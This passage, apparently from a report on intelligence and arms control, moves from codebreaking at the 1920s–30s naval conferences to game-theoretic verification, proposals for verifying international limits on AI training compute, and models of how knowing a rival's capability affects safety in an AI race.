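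On 10 December Tokyo dropped its demand for a 10:7 ratio and accepted 10:6 in return for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific. The treaty also let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, so the result was close to Tokyo's third position. The freeze was an easy concession for Hughes because leading senators had already told the American delegation that Congress would not pay for new bases there.

### How much the codebreaking mattered

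Popular accounts give the codebreakers much of the credit. According to HistoryNet, American negotiators knew Japan's fallback position and pushed Japan from a ratio of 10:7 down to 10:6, a difference of three battleships. A history published by the U.S. Army reports that Yardley's team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, and that knowing the lowest ratio Japan would accept gave the United States a powerful position.

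Historians who have studied the conference more closely are less sure. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, agrees that the decrypts helped the Americans force Japan to its minimum, and notes that naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide a war. But he adds that Japan might have accepted the ratio anyway, because Britain and the United States both wanted it and were in a strong position. *The New York Times* had even guessed where Japan would give way.

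Markle concludes that the decrypts mostly confirmed a plan Hughes had made before the conference. The dates support this. On 27 November, the day before Tokyo sent its list, Hughes told the American ambassador in Tokyo that he would stand by his original proposal. The ambassador had already reported that the Japanese prime minister was satisfied with the proportions, apart from "slight modifications", and that he himself saw no need for great concessions to Kato. So Hughes had learned much of what mattered through ordinary diplomacy.

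The decrypted cables may still have made it easier for Hughes to wait. Without them, two more weeks of Japanese refusals might have persuaded him to offer a ratio of 10:6.5. This remains a guess, because no surviving record shows how the American delegation weighed the decrypts. An effect on Hughes's confidence is more plausible than the claim that Yardley's bureau won three battleships.

Japan scrapped far fewer ships than Britain or the United States, and Ferris judges that it did better than either in naval terms. On 1 December Kato had warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, a naval race would leave Japan with less than 60% of American strength. In the years that followed, Britain and Japan built up to their limits, but Congress would not pay for the US Navy to do the same, and the real ratio of British, American and Japanese strength moved close to 5:4:3. The US Navy lost more of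 its lead over Japan this way than Hughes had gained by holding out for 10:6.

### One negotiation or many

The theorem partly explains Hughes's position. The smuggler did best by saving its secret for the last week, when nothing the smuggler revealed could hurt it later. Hughes faced a similar situation at the Washington conference, which was meant to settle battleship strength for ten years. If he held back to protect his source, he might never have another chance to use it on a question as important. A government that expects to negotiate over the same matter every few months has more reason to pass up some opportunities.

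Hughes also used the bureau's decrypts in a dispute with Japan over the Pacific island of Yap, according to a history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The bureau kept working after the Washington conference, until 1929, but its later value turned out to be modest, which Hughes could not have known in 1921. It supplied useful reports on Japanese policy in China but gave American negotiators nothing at the next naval conference, in Geneva in 1927, partly because it could not intercept the relevant cables.

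The theorem also has to be adapted, because Tokyo knew its own instructions. American conduct could instead have revealed that someone in Washington was reading them, and Japan would then have changed its codes. How much Hughes's firmness gave away depends on what he would have done without the cables. Suppose Tokyo had put the chance that the Americans were reading its messages at 5%, and thought a delegation that could read them would have a 90% chance of holding out for 10:6. If a delegation without the cables had a 60% chance of holding out, Hughes's refusal to move should have raised Tokyo's estimate only to 7%. If that chance was just 10%, the estimate should have risen to 32%.

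Hughes had publicly announced the 10:6 ratio at the start, had British support and could point to the existing size of the fleets, so Tokyo had plenty of ordinary explanations for his stubbornness. A sudden move from 10:7 to 10:6 the day after Tokyo sent its list would have been much harder to explain. These ordinary explanations made the decrypts safe to use, and they are also why historians doubt the decrypts' importance.

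### How Britain used its decrypts in 1930

Britain had a better opportunity nine years later, when it hosted a naval conference in London. Its codebreakers at the Government Code and Cypher School read the traffic of every delegation, while Yardley had read only Japan's. According to Ferris, the codebreakers even revealed what the civilian and naval members of the Japanese delegation were hiding from each other.

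The main dispute was over heavy cruisers. Japan wanted 70% of the American number, and the United States refused. Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, quietly suggested a compromise to the Japanese in case of deadlock, and the Americans never suspected his role. The Americans would have the right to 18 heavy cruisers but would delay starting the last three until near the end of the treaty, so Japan would have close to 70% in practice. Craigie could then read how each delegation described his proposals to its own government.

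Craigie's compromise was a natural one for a mediator to suggest, so it didn't reveal that he had read decrypted messages. He also used what he knew to find terms that both sides could accept. Ferris thinks he might have managed this without the decrypts, but with much more difficulty. The decrypts also made Britain more willing to compromise, because they confirmed that the split within the Japanese delegation, which might have seemed a bluff, was real.

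Sometimes Britain wanted others to see what it knew. A French diplomat in Tokyo was urging Japan to take positions on submarines that could have wrecked the conference. The British and Americans asked the French and Japanese foreign ministries about the proposals directly, to end any intrigue by showing they had noticed it. As with the company and its faulty lock, revealing the information did them little harm, provided nobody learned where it came from. British officials had told the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, what they knew but not how they had found out.

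### What publication cost

Stimson had closed Yardley's bureau the year before, and later explained that gentlemen should not read each other's mail. Yardley, who needed money, described the conference in *The American Black Chamber* (1931), and a Japanese translation appeared the same year. An American army officer who reviewed the book that June found many exaggerations but judged the basic facts correct.

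William Friedman, who led the army's new codebreaking unit, later wrote in a classified history that Yardley's book had damaged American security and made it harder to fund his own work. His complaint is plausible, though he thought Yardley was a disgruntled careerist and, as the head of an underfunded office, had reason to blame someone else. In 1933 federal agents seized the manuscript of Yardley's second book, *Japanese Diplomatic Secrets*, which contained many of the decoded telegrams, and the government kept it from the public for about fifty years, according to Markle.

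It is harder to say how much intelligence the United States lost because of the book. Japan learned from it that its diplomatic codes had been weak, but the Japanese navy was already protecting some of its messages with a cipher machine in 1930, before Yardley published. Friedman's unit later broke Purple, Japan's most important diplomatic cipher, before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The book may therefore have sped up changes that Japan was making anyway, and it did not end American codebreaking against Japan.

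Britain's secret leaked in a similar way. Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister during the London conference, later told an American diplomat that British officials decoded every message to and from the American embassy in London. Ferris reports that American officials took the danger much more seriously before the next London conference, in 1936. In the theorem, the uninformed player can learn a secret only by watching how the informed player acts. Hughes and Craigie acted carefully enough to protect their sources, but Yardley and MacDonald later gave those sources away by talking about them.

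## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Hughes could tell from Tokyo's telegrams what Japan would sign, but not whether it would keep its word. States check compliance with an agreement through inspections, sensors or records, a process called verification. Verification can deter cheating without catching every breach, but a state that opens its laboratories and bases to inspectors may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

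### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state gains v if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth (1 − d)v − dL on average, while keeping the agreement is worth zero. Cheating has no advantage over compliance once d reaches v/(v + L). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, inspectors need to catch only one breach in five.

To deter cheating, inspectors must catch a larger share of breaches when the gain from cheating is larger or the penalty is smaller. If cheating could bring a decisive strategic advantage worth 10 and the penalty stayed at 4, they would have to catch 71% of breaches. If other states would not punish a breach at all, inspectors would have to catch every one early enough to deprive the cheat of its gain.

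False alarms make the task harder, because an honest state also risks the penalty. If inspectors accuse an honest state with probability f, the chance of detection has to be at least (v + fL)/(v + L). In the example, a false alarm rate of 5% raises the threshold from 20% to 24%.

### What inspectors see besides violations

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to catch cheating without exposing the inspected state to attack. Often no level of monitoring does both, so two states cannot agree to limit their arms even when both would prefer limits to an arms race.

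Daley's essay *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes a negotiation that faced this trade-off. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have given some assurance, but also a chance for inspectors to spy. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The two governments disagreed about other things too, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

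A hypothetical example shows when a workable level of monitoring exists. Suppose inspectors must catch 20% of breaches and would recognise half of those at the sites they see. They then need to see 40% of a country's sites. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 0.3 to the inspected state, and that opening every site would reduce its security by 0.6, with the loss proportional to the share opened. The state will open up to half of its sites, so any share between 40% and 50% is acceptable to both sides. If opening every site reduced its security by 1, the state would open at most 30%, and no deal would be possible.

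### Two properties of a technology

The trade-off is much worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attributed the difference to how a technology's military and civilian uses are related. Almost all technology has both uses, so they looked for properties that differ between technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on what the two versions look like, whether developers make them differently, where their owners put them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A second property, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who come to count one kind of drone may also learn about other drones built with the same parts, and about whatever else is on the base.

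In the numerical example, inspectors must see a larger share of sites when the military version of a technology is hard to distinguish, and the state will open a smaller share when the technology is highly integrated, meaning that it has many uses. Suppose inspectors recognise 80% of violations when the military version is easy to distinguish and 25% when it is not. The state loses 0.3 by opening every site when the technology has few uses and 1 when it has many.

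| Military version | Uses | Sites inspectors must see | Sites the state will open | Vaynman and Volpe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few | 25% | 100% | Best prospects for an agreement |
| Hard to tell apart | Few | 80% | 100% | Possible, with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Many | 25% | 30% | Possible, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Many | 80% | 30% | A "dead zone" |

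Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

Limits on long-range missiles became easier to verify as missiles and space rockets grew more distinct. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for spaceflight. The Americans therefore demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Better satellites probably helped, but in a 1971 estimate American intelligence analysts emphasised the growing physical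 differences between the two kinds of rocket.

Nuclear technology has few uses, but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. West German officials worried that the Soviets would use the inspections for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology. Nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

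Navies did not want foreigners in their shipyards, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 provided for no inspections. Each power could rely on its own intelligence services because heavy guns and armour made a battleship easy to recognise.

Anti-satellite weapons are the clearest case from the dead zone. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have done so, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information inspections would disclose could create an "unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

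This case is also the best evidence for the theory, because the same two governments agreed on missile limits in 1979 and 1987 while their talks on anti-satellite weapons made no progress. Bad relations alone cannot explain that difference. Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support, one as moderate and five as neutral, but these totals are less persuasive because they assigned the categories and the ratings themselves. One of the 23 is motor vehicles, where there may be no agreement because nobody wanted one. The moderate case is biotechnology since 1953, which has a treaty but no means of checking compliance, as Biopreparat showed.

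### Where AI fits

AI is not among the 24 technologies, so placing it in the scheme requires judgement. Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in code that outsiders cannot see, and states will use AI in so many ways that access to one system could expose others. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use such technologies instead of whether they have them, but other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

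How hard it is to check compliance depends on what an agreement limits. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to judge what a system is for, while a limit on the largest training runs would require them only to measure size. A cluster of thousands of chips, with its power supply and cooling, is hard to disguise. Daley places such clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. They are visible, but the same cluster may serve paying customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. A limit on computing power therefore seems to belong in the third row of the table, where a deal is possible only if inspectors see enough to check compliance but not much more.

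States could widen that margin, much as separating missiles from space rockets did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. An inspector in a data centre that did only civilian work would learn less about the country's defences. But governments would lose some of the convenience of running everything on the same machines.

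### Four things to check

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips because they are physical objects, unlike software, and few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for an ideal agreement, in which states would approve a safety case before anyone built a dangerous system, because experts do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write such rules. A brief by the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines verification more broadly to include checking what a system can do and whether its developer tested it properly.

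The most detailed scheme comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each developer would declare its chips and what it did with them, and inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The declarations are accurate.
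- The declared work follows the rules.
- Known data centres are not doing undeclared work on a large scale.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A cheat will choose whichever breach inspectors are least likely to catch. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 60% of the time, a forbidden experiment 80%, undeclared work at a known site 40% and a hidden site 10%. The cheat would build a hidden site, so inspectors would have only a 10% chance of catching the breach, half the rate required in the first example. Raising the detection rate for false declarations to 90% would not help, because the cheat would still build a hidden site.

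Using several independent methods can strengthen the weakest point of verification, which is finding hidden sites. If three methods each had a 10% chance of finding a hidden site and failed independently, at least one would find it about 27% of the time. The chance would be lower if all three relied on the same incomplete list of chips.

### What each method shows and leaks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Visits by inspectors and records of where chips go support these layers.

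| Method | What it can show | What it may give away | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chip ownership and location | Whether someone has gathered chips at a hidden site | The size and location of a country's computing base | Inspectors know how to check inventories, but many existing chips are untracked |
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data produced a model | Models and data, if the security fails | Commercial versions exist but are probably breakable |
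| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The traffic itself, if someone tampers with the device | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Whether chips did more work than their owner declared | The pace of research and spare capacity | Researchers still have to solve technical problems, then fit the sensors |
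| Inspectors on site | Tampering, missing chips, concealed rooms | Whatever the inspectors see and remember | Arms control has decades of experience, but inspectors have to know where to look |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Trade secrets outside the agreement | Could start soonest, with uncertain reliability |
| National intelligence | Any breach, without the other side's consent | The source, if a government publishes its evidence | Already in use, but hard for third parties to confirm |

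Chip records matter most for finding hidden sites. Inspectors would track a random sample of chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them. They would also have to account for chips already in circulation, including smuggled ones. Telling a rival where the data centres are might help it choose targets in a war, but Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

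Features inside the chips offer the most detailed evidence. A chip can be designed to start only with approved system software, which can then sign a certificate recording which code and data it used. But Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip. At $30,000 each, replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion.

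Some designs would go further and make chips stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue. Hidden data centres would then become useless. But whoever granted the permission could also shut down a rival's AI industry in a crisis, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. Sensors can check the work a data centre did against the work its owner declared, but a margin of error that is harmless at a small site can hide a lot of computing at a large one. With a 5% margin, a site with 10,000 chips could use 500 of them for undeclared work, and a site with 100,000 could use 5,000, more than twice as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. The problem grows as developers learn to do more with each chip.

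To check a declaration, inspectors could repeat random segments of a training run on their own trusted machines and compare the results. If a developer had falsified 10% of the segments, three random checks would have a 27% chance of finding a false one. If it had falsified 1%, inspectors would need 23 checks for a better than 20% chance. These figures assume that repeating a false segment always exposes it, but a developer might invent records that pass the test. Researchers are still working on ways to prevent this.

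Whistleblowers can expose violations without any new technology. The published papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and a secret that many people share is hard to keep. If a breach needed 100 people and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. With ten people, it would be 10%, and a government could choose those ten for their loyalty. Even the Soviet biological weapons programme, which involved far more people, violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about 14 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected. Fewer people may also need to know about a breach as AI takes over more of the work.

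The layers also protect each other. A state that wanted to tamper with chips would need engineers, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues found a plausible countermeasure for every way of cheating they identified, but most of these countermeasures are designs that nobody has yet built or tested against a determined state.

Harack and colleagues are similarly optimistic about data centres. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computations that data centres perform, but could after five years of serious effort. In reaching this view, they assumed that developers could spread training over many small sites, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and spies would use AI for secret work that treaties also had to cover. Even after those five years, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons. The promise that Bessent reported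 from Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in military decisions, would probably be just as hard to verify.

### Confirming a claim without seeing the evidence

An inspection is less of a risk if the inspector can learn only whether a claim is true. Cryptographers call a method that achieves this a zero-knowledge proof. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear disarmament, to let inspectors confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design.

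Both sides start with one warhead that they accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors chose it at random from a deployed missile. They send neutrons through this warhead and through the object under test, and a bank of detectors behind each one counts those that get through. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly starts each detector at a fixed total minus the count a genuine warhead would produce there. The total in this example is 1,000, and all the figures are invented.

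| | Starting count | Neutrons through a genuine warhead | Total | Neutrons through a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Detector 2 | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 450 | 900 |

Every detector behind a genuine warhead ends up with a count of about 1,000, so the inspector learns only that the object matches. Chance would typically shift a count by about 32 either way, so counts of 1,100 or 900 stand out.

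The owner might choose starting counts that suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. A set that suits the fake will end up behind the genuine warhead half the time and give uneven readings there. An owner who tried the trick in ten tests would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection in all of them. In a 2016 trial, researchers used this method to tell apart arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, which are far simpler than warheads.

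*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a way to do something similar for AI. While a developer trains a model, its hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing them. Later the developer takes the data to a neutral data centre that both governments guard, where the fingerprint is used to confirm that nobody has changed them. The other government's tests run there, and only the results leave the building. The tests can also stay secret, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

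A simpler version already works. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran a trial in which each could inspect the code before it ran on data they kept private from one another. The trial relied on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that is meant to keep data secret even while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to keep out a major power's hackers.

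Unlike a purely mathematical proof, the method therefore depends on hardware when it is applied to AI. Both governments would have to trust the machine that makes the fingerprints and the building where the tests run. They would also have to agree on tests that measure the right thing, since they have no equivalent of a genuine warhead for comparison. Each pass or fail reveals very little about a model, but a government that could run thousands of tests of its own choosing could piece together a detailed picture.

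The neutron test cannot rule out that a country has other, undeclared warheads, and a fingerprint from a declared training run cannot rule out undeclared runs. Inspectors would still need chip records, informants or intelligence to find them.

### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

Daley accepts that these tools are promising but argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance without having to limit them. A government that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage.

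AI can speed up this cycle, because the software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of routine reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better systems.

In the earlier example, inspectors had to see 40% of sites and the state was willing to open 50%. Suppose better software helps inspectors recognise 60% of violations instead of half, so they need to see only 33% of sites. If the same software raises the state's loss from opening every site from 0.6 to 1, the state will open only 30%, and there is no deal. Domestic opponents could also prevent a deal, without any change in technology, if they raised the required chance of detection from 20% to 30%, because inspectors would then have to see 60% of sites.

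The software could equally make a deal easier. If it doubled the inspectors' skill and left the cost at 0.6, they would need to see only 20% of sites. The danger Daley identifies is real, but its size depends on how much less useful to spies the software's designers can make the reports. Harack's neutral data centre is meant to do this by releasing only results. Daley replies that no one has shown this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state, and that spies could fill some of the gaps from other sources, such as satellite pictures and job advertisements.

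Daley recommends measuring how much each method leaks when inspectors use it repeatedly, and having the two countries' experts test the methods together before their governments settle on negotiating positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades. He also warns that a threshold based on training will become outdated, partly because some models now become more capable by doing more computation when they answer a question. Baker and colleagues expect any fixed limit to fail eventually, and see verification as a way to learn about the most advanced systems early enough to prepare defences before others can build them.

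### If one side intends to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that Beijing wants a treaty because it "intends to cheat". American courts would make American companies comply, they say, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms treaties. They also argue that China is behind in AI, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down.

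The article argues that meaningful verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. According to a note at the end, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, after one of the authors had developed the ideas in conversation with it. The argument is sound when applied to rules about how people use a model, but weaker when applied to limits on the size of training runs, because those runs leave physical traces.

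Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, yet they want Washington to deny China chips and remote access to them. That policy also depends on knowing where chips are and who uses them. It does not require China's cooperation, but they admit that current controls leak badly.

Proposals for verification assume that some states will try to cheat. Baker and colleagues count a method as effective only if it works against a state determined to hide a breach. In the inspection condition, a government's intentions do not matter as long as it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Dodge and Hochberg's point about the law still matters, because an American company that broke the treaty would risk exposure in US courts and newspapers. Inspectors would have to make up for the lack of such scrutiny in China, so the same number of inspections in each country might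 not give equal assurance.

Refusing an inspection is also ambiguous. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, but Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no weapons left to hide. They suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips and partial penalties. Each step gives an innocent state another chance to clear itself but also gives a guilty state more time. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

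Better monitoring does not help when governments are unwilling to punish violations. In the Versailles example, Dodge and Hochberg write that other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to punish them. In the inspection condition, the chance of detection was high but L was close to zero. A government also would not learn from verification how its rival will use a lead, so commitments to restraint need their own penalties.

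Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and the loss of shared benefits among the possible penalties for breaking an AI agreement. The United States has already imposed many of its chip controls on China, so threatening more would add less to L than it once would have. Washington could create a larger penalty by relaxing some controls in return for monitoring, because China could then lose access to chips by cheating. Baker and colleagues make a related case for checking how buyers use exported chips instead of banning sales to whole countries. Dodge and Hochberg would object that China could stockpile the chips before it cheated. The strength of that objection depends on how many chips the United States sold at a time and how quickly inspectors could notice a breach.

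## How knowing a rival's progress changes a race

Inspections, espionage and honest disclosure all give a government more accurate information about its rival. This information removes one of the main causes of war in Fearon's bargaining model. But it can do harm in a race to build a dangerous technology, because a government that learns its rival is close behind may cut back on safety to stay ahead.

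### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, x, between 0 and an upper limit, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the best performance builds the AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

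A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much the team loses by coming second. At η = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at η = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model to include luck, for a race between two states. If k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> are their performances, state 1 wins with probability

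1 / (1 + e<sup>−m(k<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>2</sub>)</sup>).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how likely a small lead in performance is to bring victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

Suppose two states know that they are equally capable. If one reduces its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, where m measures how decisive the race is. Winning is worth ηs more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by ηsmε/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and making those victories less safe lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. These effects balance when s = 2/(ηm). With η at 0.9, safety falls quickly as the race becomes more decisive.

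| Decisiveness, m | Safety that both states choose | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 89% |

### When the better performer always wins

As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the two models agree. If both states know the capability gap between them is Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard chooses (1 − η) times the leader's level.

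With η = 0.9 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a level of precaution of 1/3 and the laggard chooses 1/30. The leader's extra precaution uses up its whole advantage, so it barely wins. The laggard could overtake it by going just below 1/30, but it would then get slightly less than 1/30, whereas it gets exactly 1/30 (0.1 × 1/3) by losing. The leader gets 1/3, and if it took any more care, the laggard would win and the leader would get only 1/300.

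The race ends in disaster two times out of three, even though both states know everything and neither makes a mistake. If the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

### What each side knows

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case of public knowledge with two others. In one, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. In the other, no state knows even its own. This can happen because a laboratory may know how many researchers and chips it has without knowing how hard the problem is.

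Emery-Xu and colleagues use η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44 in their main figure. If the better performer always wins, two states that know nothing about capability both choose a safety level of μ/(2η), or 0.8. A state that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(1 + η). A weak state takes few precautions because it will probably lose, so it rarely suffers the consequences of its recklessness. Stronger states have to take such rivals into account, and even the strongest possible state chooses only 0.76.

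The effect of revealing capabilities depends on what the states find out:

| Capabilities of the two states | Risk if capabilities are unknown | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 20% | 37% | 89% |
| 1.2 and 0.3 | 20% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0 | 20% | 79% | 56% |

Two strong states that discover they are nearly level become much more reckless. A strong state that discovers it is far ahead stops cutting corners. Averaged over every possible pair, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% for both private and public knowledge, so here the good and bad effects almost exactly cancel. They don't cancel everywhere:

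| Upper limit of capability, μ | Enmity, η | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

When capabilities vary widely, a race is more dangerous if the two states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. If each knows only its own, the danger comes from a weak state winning, which is rare because its rival must also be weak. If each knows the other's, the race is dangerous when their capabilities are close, even if both states are strong.

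More competitors usually increase the risk. With the same η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, going from two teams to five raises it from 20% to 68% when capabilities are unknown, and from 49% to about 74% when they are private or public. The exception is when capabilities are private and vary very widely, because having more teams then makes a weak winner less likely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that ignorance of one's own capability is never more dangerous than private knowledge of it, however decisive the race. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. In their figure, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At m = 6 the outcome is still far from certain, since a lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time. At extremely high m the difference in risk must shrink again, because the two risks are practically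 equal in the limit.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four cases, sorted by how large the gap was and whether the states knew about it.

| | States could see the gap | States could not see the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Small gap** | The space race: high risk | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk |
| **Large gap** | The Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |

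The space race fits the theory well. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority but changed his mind after Sputnik. An American launch failed in December 1957, and the country's first satellite reached orbit the next month.

South Africa is a weaker example of secrecy preventing a close race. It completed its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, and its secrecy may have spared it a stronger foreign reaction. But it was far behind the superpowers, and its neighbours had no nuclear programmes to speed up.

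The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to finish first. It tested the bomb in 1945 after calculations had shown that an explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might.

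Germany was far behind, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. In the model, that knowledge would have made the race safer. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become obvious. By then the programme had other purposes that did not depend on Germany's progress.

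### What the models leave out

Both models fix each side's capability before the race starts. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to increase its budget much. That is doubtful for AI, where companies have greatly increased their spending from one year to the next. A government that learns it is behind can take less care over safety, but it can also spend more, steal research or cut off its rival's supply of chips.

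The models also assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. If most of the damage fell on the country that caused it, that country would have more reason to be careful. A government might also consider its rival's victory worse than a disaster, which the models rule out by keeping η at or below 1.

In the basic version, only the winner can cause an accident. But a losing laboratory may also run dangerous tests, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too. If both states' precautions matter equally, each bears the full burden of its own while its rival gets part of the benefit. With unknown capabilities and the settings used above, their formula gives a safety level of 0.44 instead of 0.8, and a risk of 56% instead of 20%.

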